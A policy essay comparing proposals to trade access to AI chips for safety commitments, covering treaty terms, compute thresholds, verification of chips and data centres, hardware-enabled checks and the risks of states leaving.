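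O'Keefe doubts that states would let an international body regulate their AI industries directly. Instead, a central organisation would publish standards, and each member would write them into its own law. The organisation's experts would inspect or evaluate members, as the IAEA does. Members would also assess one another, as the Financial Action Task Force has its members do for its rules against money laundering. The most influential members, above all the United States, would use intelligence, diplomacy and prosecutions beyond their own borders to find and correct lapses. O'Keefe says this last check already happens in other regimes, often implicitly, but here it would make the largest chip supplier one of the judges of whether members comply.

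### Payment for restraint

O'Keefe argues that suppliers should make payments rather than rely only on withholding chips, because payments would attract members and compensate them for the burden of the rules. He is also concerned about a problem that would exist even without a treaty. The first countries to develop advanced AI may take an outsized share of the gains and make it harder for others to catch up, and people who live on their wages may lose them if AI replaces their labour. He considers it a moral imperative to use the gains to lift the whole world economy, and thinks a credible plan for doing so would help the United States compete with China's development programmes.

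These reasons favour different recipients. If the benefits are offered in exchange for restraint, they should go mainly to states that could otherwise host dangerous training, such as rich Gulf states that can afford enormous data centres. Fairness would favour the poorest countries, which have hardly any AI chips to misuse. Gomes cites a count in which only 30 countries had public cloud regions with graphics processors. China and the United States together had 49 such regions, and the rest of the world had 52. A country with none gives up very little, at least for now, by promising not to train a frontier model. O'Keefe wants the benefits to go especially to members in the Global South, so much of the sharing would be for fairness, although he also describes it as compensation.

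Belfield faces the same difficulty. He observes that many international agreements on sharing benefits look more like deals than gifts. Under the Nagoya Protocol, for example, poorer countries give access to their genetic resources and receive a share of what others make from them. He suggests that the data used to train models might play a similar role for AI. Misuse of AI in a poor country could also harm rich ones, which gives rich countries a reason to pay to prevent it. But he leaves the question of how much bargaining power the Global South has to later research.

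Countries may also be able to get help without accepting safeguards. O'Keefe warns that Chips for Peace might have to compete with Chinese technological aid offered on looser terms, and concludes that members would have to be correspondingly generous. Unconditional help could come from friendly countries too. Belfield mentions that Anne Bouverot, who led the French AI summit, called for a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest and a "1% AI" scheme to finance computing infrastructure in developing countries. A government that could get chips through such schemes would have less reason to accept inspections in exchange for chips from elsewhere.

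The exchange also has to make sense for the country offering access. In JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a Harvard law student who otherwise supports Chips for Peace asks what the United States would gain by sharing its most advanced AI. Less-developed states might exploit the technology without contributing anything, or in the worst case use it against the United States and its allies. She answers that an American offer would prevent China from making a similar one and building an alliance around it.

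That answer would justify an offer to any wavering country, whether or not it had safeguards, which turns the exchange back into political aid. O'Keefe's scheme allows a better answer, that the recipient contributes its restraint. That restraint is valuable to the United States mainly if the recipient could otherwise have hosted dangerous training. As for hostile use, O'Keefe accepts that a state could defect and keep a badly designed benefit, so he wants benefits that remain safe even if the recipient breaks the agreement.

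The JOLT Digest commentary also discusses whom to invite. If the members admit every country, they may share sensitive knowledge with adversaries, but any countries they exclude may learn to make their own chips and form a rival coalition. The commentary therefore proposes admitting states that are not fully like-minded but could become technologically independent. O'Keefe reasons similarly about China. He leaves open whether only democracies may join, but concedes that a successful Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the agreement unless China belonged to it. This reasoning is sensible, but it would reward a country for being able to do without the deal, and a government that wanted an invitation might invest in chip factories before safeguards.

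### Certification before export

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify jurisdictions rather than companies or projects. It would check whether a government had adopted and enforced adequate rules for civilian AI, and the government would supervise the developers. They modelled it on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how governments oversee their airlines. Certified states would refuse to import goods from uncertified jurisdictions if the supply chain involved AI, and could refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to them. Certification could require both refusals, so a country would have to help enforce the system to benefit from it.

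Belfield regards this as the proposal most similar to his own International AI Agency. His agency would instead monitor individual firms and data centres, as the IAEA monitors nuclear facilities, and might eventually inspect them itself. He places the two approaches on a spectrum, but the difference affects what a state has to accept. An auditor of governments needs fewer staff and sees fewer trade secrets. However, a government that favours its leading AI company could pass excellent laws and not enforce them, and an auditor who never enters a data centre might not notice.

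The agency would grow in five phases out of institutions that existed in 2024. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test new models, would begin by evaluating the models expected in 2025. They would then develop their international network to share data and test models together. At the regular AI summits, governments would turn the methods they agreed on into common safeguards. Compliance monitoring would start only after that, at first by simple means such as comparing what companies had published with what they had promised to publish. Audits of data centres would come last. Like the IAEA, the agency would also spread the benefits of AI, for instance by helping countries with skills and computing infrastructure.

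Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would help enforce the agency's standards. Members would export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips only to states found to comply with the safeguards. A state that complied and tracked its own chips could buy enough for frontier training. Members could reassess an excluded state if it changed its conduct. Belfield wants the rule to cover only the very top of the market, which he puts at less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

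He sets out four phases for this agreement too:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and companies report its transfers to a registry. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start one.
2. The registry becomes a chain of custody, in which the last recorded holder is responsible for a missing chip. Auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers build security features into the chips, such as a way to verify their location.
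4. Members withhold chips from states that stay outside the agency's safeguards.

The exchange begins only in the fourth phase. The first three phases tighten export controls, and governments that want to stop smuggling have reason to adopt them even if they never intend to offer a deal. Belfield counts this in the phases' favour, since they keep the option of a deal open. But a government could also stop after the third phase, having made its embargo much more effective without offering other states anything.

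Belfield admits that China might see the agreement as a further act of hostility. He replies that the existing controls cut off all access to advanced chips, while his agreement would at least provide a way to regain it. This contrast is less sharp now that Washington has allowed some sales. The reply is also in tension with his view that the agency would most likely consist of American allies without China, partly because the allies fear Chinese espionage. If China cannot join the agency that sets and checks the safeguards, it has little reason to believe that complying would restore its access to chips.

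### Chips without frontier training

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers believe that superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably kill everyone. Their draft treaty of November 2025 would therefore stop large training runs instead of making them safer. Every member, including the United States and China, would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold at which American developers had to report a run under the 2023 executive order. Members would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval in advance, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

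Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Members would also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips, because these advances would let developers reach dangerous capabilities while staying below the limits.

In return, a member could keep owning AI chips and running existing models on them. Private owners would keep their data centres. Members could sell AI chips to one another with a presumption of approval, while sales to non-members would face a presumption of denial. For chip-making equipment, even a sale between members would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing, because a factory can produce chips for many years after its owner has left the treaty. The treaty's technical body could also permit larger training runs for purposes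 it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

For a health ministry this could be a good bargain, because it loses only future improvements in general-purpose models. A government that wants its own frontier model would receive hardware that it may not use to build one, although its rivals would face the same ban. Scher and colleagues also count it as an incentive that members can make and possess chips "without a protective response from other states". These responses range from sabotage over computer networks to the seizure or bombing of data centres, all as a last resort after diplomacy and sanctions. Members could also take such measures against non-members. Part of what a state receives is therefore freedom from a threat that the members themselves make, which is hardly a payment in O'Keefe's sense.

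The value of the offer also depends on when it is made. Members may keep the models that exist when the treaty comes into force, so the reward grows with each year of progress. But Scher and colleagues warn that once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe in use, inspectors would have to control use as well as training, and would need more invasive methods to do it. Existing applications would then be harder to permit.

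### Conditions built into the chip

Gomes begins with the countries that cannot train frontier models. He argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative drive people to sources that nobody can monitor, citing a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months before the US Justice Department broke it up. He proposes that manufacturers build a tamper-resistant module into each chip to keep a verifiable record of its use, and that governments relax export restrictions on chips with such modules. The manufacturer would gain customers, the exporting government would gain a means of oversight, and the buyer would get chips in return for accepting the module. Since the module works the same way wherever the chip goes, the buyer's alliances should matter less.

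Under the initial rules, chips would log every training run above a set size, the most capable models would run only on approved hardware so that nobody could copy them freely, and each chip would have to confirm its compliance at regular intervals. Gomes stresses that these rules would not restrict what anyone may train. Recipients would therefore give up less under this bargain than under the others, but at first it would also prevent the least, because a state could train a dangerous model as long as it logged the run. Gomes expects governments to add rules through multilateral negotiation as trust grows.

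The more distinctive part of the proposal is a set of regional attestation authorities, which Gomes would set up under bodies such as the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the South American trade bloc Mercosur. They would verify compliance, settle disputes and adapt the standards to local law. Smaller countries would pool their experts in consortia, much as they share the regional registries that hand out internet addresses. Development banks or other funds would pay for pilot projects in health, farming and education, and for national institutions able to test models and audit the logs. Gomes fears that without such arrangements, the Global South would receive a system that it "can use but cannot govern".

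Recipients might well trust a regional authority more than one in Washington, but suppliers might doubt it because its officials would be judging their neighbours and sometimes their own governments. Gomes partly addresses this concern with a multilateral body above the regional ones and gradually escalating penalties. A violator would first have to correct the problem under closer monitoring, and could then lose its certification. In serious cases, the multilateral body could prompt states to impose export controls and withdraw access to shared compute. A chip that missed its regular check would lose some capability but would not shut down.

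The main terms of the five proposals are as follows.

| Proposal | What a state accepts | What it receives | Who judges | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organisation (Trager and colleagues) | National AI rules that meet a common standard | Certification, and with it trade in AI goods and inputs | The organisation, by auditing governments | Loss of certification and of that trade |
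| Chips for Peace | Safety rules for frontier AI, benefit-sharing, controls on exports to non-members | Continued access to frontier chips and models; further help or cash, especially for poorer members | A central body, fellow members and the most influential states | Expulsion and loss of frontier hardware and software |
| Secure Chips Agreement | The agency's safeguards and tracking of chips | Large purchases of state-of-the-art chips | Member states, with the International AI Agency | No more such chips until the state complies |
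| Halt on large training | No run above 10^24 FLOP, supervised chips, limits on research | Chips for existing models and approved uses | A technical body under a US-Chinese council | Surrender of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
| Safety-conditioned exports | Chips that log large training runs | Easier imports and funded pilot projects | Regional authorities under a multilateral body | Closer monitoring, then suspension, then loss of compute |

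### Whether the suppliers follow their own rules

A state that sells chips for money, or refuses to sell them, takes on no obligations regarding its own AI. The leaders of an entente would deliberately train more advanced AI than everyone else. Conditional access can be just as one-sided if only the state receiving the chips has to meet the condition.

O'Keefe avoids this on paper, because the United States would make the same three commitments as every other member. But expulsion, which means losing access to frontier chips and software, would hurt the United States less than other members, since American companies design most of the chips and develop many of the leading models. The allies could in theory answer an American violation by withholding Dutch lithography machines or Taiwanese production. However, as Belfield notes in another context, the East Asian allies rely on the United States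 for their defence against China, so they would think hard before trying it. O'Keefe says the scheme probably works best if private companies do most of the frontier development. Governments may be lenient with their national champions, and a government that built frontier models for its own security agencies would have to police itself.

The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose could discipline a chip-supplying country more effectively than a ban on chip exports. A country that makes its own chips can ignore an export ban, but its companies still need foreign customers. If the United States failed certification, American firms could lose the right to sell goods that depend on AI in every certified country.

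Belfield would have members regulate their own developers, and a company that refused oversight could not accumulate enough chips for a frontier run. He also describes a frontier AI project led by the United States with its allies and leading companies. The project would get new chips first and might eventually be their only buyer for a specified period. The US government would probably make the main decisions and have the greatest access to the results. When the project upgraded to the next generation of chips, it could sell the old ones to licensed organisations in participating states. Belfield treats the project as a separate scenario and suggests that the agency could oversee it. But if governments adopted both ideas, the project would undercut the chips agreement, because states that complied with the safeguards would have to wait for chips that the suppliers had finished with. Belfield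 himself bases the incentive on how quickly chips go out of date, which he puts at years or even months.

If manufacturers put Gomes's modules only in exported chips, an American company could buy unmonitored chips at home. Gomes wants all newly made AI chips to have the modules, and he would require several parties to authorise any remote restriction so that no single government could disable another country's chips. That would demand far more of the supplier than a change in export licensing, and he acknowledges that getting manufacturers to take part is harder than the engineering.

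The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would place the tightest limits on the suppliers. The United States and China would both give up large training runs, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks. But the two countries would also run the treaty as the first members of its Executive Council. The council could find a violation or order a surprise inspection only by consensus, so either country could block a decision against itself. The council could also amend the treaty without a vote by the other member countries.

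The draft partly compensates for this. Washington and Beijing would each run their own verification, and inspectors from both would have to approve every training run above 10^22 FLOP. Any member with credible evidence of a serious violation could also act before the council had ruled. The two powers would therefore have good ways to restrain each other. Smaller members would have much less protection if the two agreed to relax the limits for themselves.

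## Which safeguards a state would accept and how they could be checked

Before accepting chips on such terms, a government would want to know what inspectors would see and what its developers could no longer do. The proposals draw on five safeguards, listed here from least to most demanding: a register of chips, reports on large training runs, evaluation of models before release, approval before training, and a ceiling on the size of runs. A government could accept only the less demanding ones. But nobody can check a rule about training without knowing where the chips are, so in practice the register comes first.

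### What a state reveals and what it forgoes

The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give each government 120 days to register every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s. Each entry would list the cluster's location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

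A register requires a government to disclose its computing capacity, including any clusters that its army or intelligence services own, but does not limit what anyone trains. The disclosure also gives other states a list of targets. Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that chips gathered in declared sites are easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable, but a government that fears a strike on its data centres will see it as a disadvantage.

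Reporting adds information about what the chips compute. Besides the American order of 2023, the main example is the European Union's AI Act. According to Gomes, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, which brings extra duties for its developer. The European Commission also treats 10^23 FLOP as one sign that a model is general-purpose. A report can be as short as a name, a date and a FLOP count, but companies guard even that. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company's December 2026 disclosure about training compute hurt the company competitively, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

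An evaluation before release requires the developer to give outsiders access to the model itself. Testers cannot rely on the model's trained refusals of dangerous requests, because further training can remove them. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers did this to a commercial model with ten training examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. The developer gives up the right to release a model that fails and loses some time. It can still train any model and use it internally, so this safeguard does not protect against accidents inside the company or theft of the model.

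Approval before training is much more intrusive. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty would require the developer to show inspectors all the training code and data before starting. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and would have to supply copies of the partly trained model on request and pause training if the model showed worrying abilities. Inspectors could not take storage devices off the site, but they could remember what they read. American and Chinese inspectors could each veto a run, so a company would be showing its methods to officials of a rival power.

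A ceiling on training compute makes a state give up more than other safeguards do, because its developers cannot build the largest models at all. But it can require less disclosure than some of them. If the rule is only a number, inspectors have to measure how much computing took place but don't need to examine the code. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and neither had to show the other its warhead designs. Scher and colleagues also cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below what the parties already have, since the naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships to comply.

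Which safeguards are light and which are heavy therefore depends on the state. A country without a frontier developer loses little under a high ceiling and may object more to foreigners entering its defence ministry's data centre. The United States and China would probably find a register easier to accept than a ceiling. So far the United States and the European Union have imposed reporting and testing duties on developers through their own laws, neither of which gave a rival's inspectors authority over a training run.

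### Counting chips from the factory onwards

Verification would start at the factories because so few make AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC manufacturing process, which probably only two or three plants support. Two or three companies dominate production of the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need. Inspectors can tell an AI chip from a phone chip by this memory and by circuits specialised for multiplying matrices. The draft treaty would have monitors follow each chip through fabrication, testing, packaging, assembly, sale and installation at a declared site. Production would stop wherever monitoring was not possible.

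Chips already sold are harder to account for. Governments could check distributors' sales records, look for unusual power consumption, question the technicians who build data centres and require owners to report their chips. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is easy to find and that intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Some people would rather count only new chips, arguing that these will soon outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

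Companies and customs services already hold many of the records that an international register would need, but the register, with monitors in the factories, is still a proposal.

### Inspecting a data centre

Once the chips are in a declared building, inspectors have to find out what the chips are being used for. The draft treaty lists several methods, which work best together. The operator declares each job that the chips run. Meters record power, heat and network traffic, which differ between kinds of work, and tamper-proof cameras show whether anyone has rewired or removed equipment. Inspectors rerun some of the declared jobs to confirm that the code and data produce the declared result. If these methods cannot rule out forbidden training, the operator has to switch the chips off, and inspectors check that they stay off.

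A cruder safeguard is to connect the chips with slow cables. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that only run one, so slowly connected chips can still serve users but can hardly train. This would suit a country that wanted chips only for its hospitals and ministries, and it would not have to trust electronics that another government designed.

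Most of this equipment exists. The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals in nuclear facilities, and the American nuclear regulator stations two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. The use of these methods for AI is much less developed, and Scher and colleagues describe research on it as nascent. At military and intelligence sites, the draft treaty would allow more automated checks and less physical access, but other members might see the exception as unfair, or see these sites as the obvious place to hide a training run.

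### Checks built into the chip

Permanent inspectors are expensive and unwelcome, so several researchers want to get the evidence from the chips instead. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways to do this, drawing on a 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

A location check uses a signal's travel time to limit how far away a chip can be. The chip contains a secret key that its owner cannot read. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with the key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away by fibre. Slow equipment can make a chip appear more distant than it is, but not closer, and replies to several servers narrow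 down the area. The check fails if someone extracts the key, and it does not show what the chip is computing. It also cannot find a chip that does not reply, although silence would give inspectors a reason to visit. O'Gara and colleagues see it mainly as a cheap way for honest owners to prove that they have not passed their chips to a forbidden buyer.

Chips could keep signed usage records. Each chip would count its own operations and sign the total, so that the owner could not alter it later. An inspector could add up the totals from a whole site and compare them with the declared training runs. More advanced versions might confirm which data or training methods a developer had used without disclosing them. Chips could also encrypt the links between them, which would prove which chips had worked together and could limit how many did so.

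Ordinary company records are closer to being usable. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company divides its compute, and the company plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a stricter version in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. A company would log every job's user, chip type, time, model and data, then regularly publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. They argue that the basic scheme would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. That may be accurate enough for a rule about how a company divides its compute, but not for a low ceiling on training, because 6 per cent of a fleet of 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about four days.

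Expiring licences make continued use of a chip depend on the evidence in its owner's records. The chip works only while it holds a valid cryptographic licence, which the owner can load without connecting the chip to the internet. When the licence expires, the issuer checks those records before granting another. The issuer can therefore withdraw access, so a buyer has good reason to ask who the issuer will be.

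The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, on which Gomes bases his proposal. A second processor sits beside the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It can verifiably report what the chip has done and what it will be able to do, and governments could agree to update the rules it enforces. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe two ways to address the worry that the country designing the device might hide a back door in it. The rival blocs could design it together and justify each choice to one another, or each could make its own guarantee processor, and the chip would lock if the two disagreed. Countries outside both blocs could then trust the device as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding.

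A sound design can still be sabotaged in the factory. Aarne and Petrie would therefore take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a state slips *n* compromised devices into production and inspectors sample a fraction *p*, the probability of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each chip has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being caught, inspectors have less than a 10 per cent chance of catching at least one from a batch of 100, a 63 per cent chance with a batch of 1,000, and a 95 per cent chance with a batch of 3,000. Sampling therefore protects well against a secret frontier cluster but badly against someone who needs only one weak device, for example to copy the weights of a powerful model.

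Commercial chips already include security modules that perform parts of this work, but Aarne and Petrie warn that manufacturers designed them to resist much weaker attackers than a government. O'Gara and colleagues consider resistance to physical tampering an open problem. An earlier estimate was that good mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, though less secure ones might take months. Late in 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since that estimate. Counting from then, good mechanisms would be ready between late 2027 and 2030, and manufacturers would still have to build new chips or refit old ones. A bargain that began in 2026 would therefore have to rely on registers, cameras and inspectors.

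### Sixteen chips under the draft treaty

The draft treaty shows how a limit on FLOP and a limit on unmonitored hardware have to fit together. It bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitors those above 10^22 and leaves clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. By its definition, an H100 performs 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so at 50 per cent utilisation the largest unmonitored cluster performs

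16 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10^15 operations a second

The cluster's owner could evade monitoring by reaching 10^22 FLOP in 14.6 days, but would need almost exactly four years to reach 10^24 and break the ban. Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days and two years because they assume the chips use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast.

The margin is much smaller for work on existing models, which the draft treaty limits to 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen chips would exceed that limit in about five months, or in ten weeks at 8-bit precision. The restriction matters because developers have already released the weights of many capable models and cannot recall them.

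The draft also has little margin against a government that hides a somewhat larger cluster. Scher and colleagues become unsure about detection at a thousand H100s, which would complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 23 days. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen, these chips would cost some $31 million, which almost any state could afford. In a year they could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, five times the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025. The chip limit alone cannot close this gap, so Scher and colleagues also rely on whistleblowers, intelligence services and surprise inspections.

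Someone might also link many small clusters over the internet. The draft counts chips working on the same job as one cluster, wherever they are, and restricts research into training methods that would make this easier. The rule is clear, but an inspector would have trouble noticing a breach.

### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

All these calculations assume that the number of operations indicates how dangerous a model is. Anthropic's disclosure casts doubt on that assumption, because some of the models it trained with less than 10^26 FLOP advanced the frontier. According to backslashN, the figure includes both the first stage of training and the later one. McCandlish added that relying only on a threshold of 10^26 had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, outside regulation.

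The disclosure does less to weaken a low threshold. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would still forbid a model that needs a little under 10^26. How long it would do so depends on how fast developers learn to get the same result with less computation. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold gain each year, based on a 2024 study. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate a gain of about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Developers could bring a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today down to 10^24 in a little over four years at the slower rate, or in about two years and seven months at the faster rate.

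The table uses the same arithmetic to show how long the sixteen unmonitored chips would need to match a model that initially takes 10^24 FLOP to train.

| Years of progress | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 years | 4 years |
| 1 | 16 months | 8 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 6 weeks |
| 3 | 8 weeks | 1 week |

After three years of sixfold gains, the run would fall below 10^22 FLOP, and the draft treaty would not even require its owner to report it. The table assumes that methods developed on huge clusters work equally well on sixteen chips, which may be too pessimistic. But an average can also understate sudden gains. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven, and inspectors might have little warning of a similar invention.

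In the discussion under backslashN's comment, one reader concluded that secret projects would be easier than planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Anthropic's strongest model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and this year's better methods cut that by a factor of three, a rival would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. His figures are guesses, but he is right that training one frontier model with little compute does not prove that the most dangerous models can be trained that way. However, the compute they need falls every year, and a treaty would have to last for many years.

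### Lowering the limit

The simplest response is to lower the threshold as methods improve. Anthropic described 10^26 FLOP as a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 FLOP for regulating large developers, according to 凤凰网. If methods became six times more efficient each year, they would offset that tenfold reduction in about 15 months. The draft treaty therefore lets the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change expires after thirty days unless the United States and China both agree to keep it.

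Lowering thresholds is reasonable for a few years, but it changes what the recipient of the chips has promised. A government that accepted a limit of 10^26 FLOP might find its universities under inspection after the limit dropped to 10^24. At a sixfold annual rate, keeping the same protection would also mean cutting the allowance for unmonitored clusters from 16 H100-equivalents to fewer than three after one year and less than half of one after two. Even at their slower rate, Scher and colleagues expect ordinary consumer computers to become dangerous eventually, and they think it would be wrong to monitor those.

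### Testing what a model can do

Another response is to limit capabilities directly. Scher and colleagues would prefer this, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A capability limit could therefore stop a run partway or prevent a release, but developers could not know in advance which runs it allows.

Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, suggests in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies track loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and agree on "common limits" based partly on it. No company would cross a limit until methods for understanding and monitoring AI had reached an agreed milestone. Loss might be a better measure than a FLOP count because it falls when algorithms improve, even if compute stays the same, and so captures much of what the count misses. This matters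 because loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to calculations from OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026).

Loss has serious defects as a treaty limit. Companies measure it on different texts and in different units. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits words into more pieces than OpenAI does, which gives its models a lower loss per piece and makes them look closer to any fixed limit. Measuring loss per character would remove that difference. Deliberate evasion is harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z.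 It would score badly on ordinary text and so could stay within the limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover would still welcome a limit on loss as one part of a larger system.

Loss also doesn't capture the capability a model gains in the later stage of training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss alone would push developers towards more later-stage training, which Kaplan thinks could introduce risks of its own. Anthropic proposes to combine tests of the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can escape monitoring, and measures of how much of the company's research is done by AI, with independent evaluators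 inside the company.

A limit based on what a model can do is probably the best available description of danger, but it is far harder to write into a treaty than a FLOP limit. Rival governments would have to agree on the tests and trust the people who run them. The tests may also fail to keep up with the models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

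### Limiting the research

If better algorithms undermine the threshold, governments could try to slow research into them. The draft treaty would restrict this research but not work on applications such as medical diagnosis. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it. Governments would monitor these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors examining approved training runs would also look for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest forbidden research.

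Dean and Larsen would limit the compute that companies spend on improving their models and leave the ideas unregulated. In their example, a company cuts the share of its compute spent this way from 66 per cent to 20 per cent and uses most of its chips to serve customers. The rule needs a definition of research that improves capabilities, and companies would have a strong incentive to relabel such research as safety work or product development. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would therefore rather have a definition that wrongly includes some harmless work than one that misses useful capabilities research.

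A country that wants chips for its hospitals and has no frontier laboratory would give up almost nothing by accepting a limit on research. The United States and China may find this the hardest safeguard to accept, because outsiders would have to examine what their best researchers are thinking about as well as what their machines are doing.

The restriction also becomes harder to check as AI models do more of the research. McCandlish expects this to speed up progress even if training runs do not grow much. At the chip level, a finished model that searches for better training methods looks like any other model in use, and none of the draft treaty's limits on training apply to it. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. In 2025, they did not think it obvious that existing models could contribute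 much to such research. If that changes, inspectors will have to examine what people ask their models to do, which is the information that a hospital, a bank or a defence ministry would least want to share.

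## Forms of access and what happens when a state leaves

A supplier can refuse to ship more chips to a state that leaves the agreement, but the state keeps the chips it has already received. O'Keefe warns that a departing state might "walk away with shared assets" such as compute and model weights. It could then train the kind of model the agreement was meant to prevent. He thinks the whole agreement may depend on finding help that strengthens recipients but does little damage if they defect, though he does not offer a design for it.

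How much a departure matters depends on whether suppliers can end access in time. A breakout is a member's attempt, secret or open, to train beyond the agreed limit. The response window is the time other states have to act before the breakout gives that member a decisive lead. If suppliers can end access within the window, they may be able to stop the run. Otherwise they have to rely on sanctions or force, or hope that the prospect of expulsion deters the state from trying.

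### Four forms of access

| Form of access | How fast suppliers can end it | What the state keeps | What the state can do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips it owns | They can only stop new deliveries | Chips that work for several years | Train and run any model |
| Chips that need renewed licences | When the current licence runs out | Chips that slow down or stop, unless it defeats the lock | Train and run models until the next renewal |
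| Compute rented from data centres elsewhere | Within hours or days | Any data and weights it has copied home | Train and run models under the host's rules |
| Use of finished models | Almost at once | Past answers and whatever it built with them | Put questions and tasks to the model |

Governments have practical reasons to want the first form. A health ministry that owns its chips can keep patient records inside the country, and its hospitals' software keeps running during a dispute with Washington. However, the same independence also protects a government that breaks the rules.

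Licensed chips, which slow down or stop when their licence expires, are a compromise. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that suppliers who could locate and deactivate smuggled chips might keep selling to countries they would otherwise cut off. They add that governments might need extremely high confidence in such mechanisms before relaxing any controls, and would probably still want other protections.

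A lock of this kind stops the chips only when the current licence expires. Since 100,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days, a state that renewed a 90-day licence and abandoned the safeguards the next day could finish three such runs before its chips stopped. To interrupt even the first run, the issuer would have to grant licences of less than a month. Shorter licences also mean more renewals, and a political dispute could delay any of them, including a hospital's.

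A state that rents compute has no physical access to the chips, but it can still develop frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. If two of the leading developers accept compute that its owner can switch off, a government might too.

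But those companies can choose among several providers and sue one that breaks its contract. A foreign government has much less protection if the US government orders every American provider to close its account. It might trust data centres in a third country more, if that country would resist American pressure. Renting also has a weakness for suppliers. Cutting off a customer would prevent its next training run, but the customer can copy the weights of a model it has already trained before losing access, and it may then need only a few dozen chips at home to run the model.

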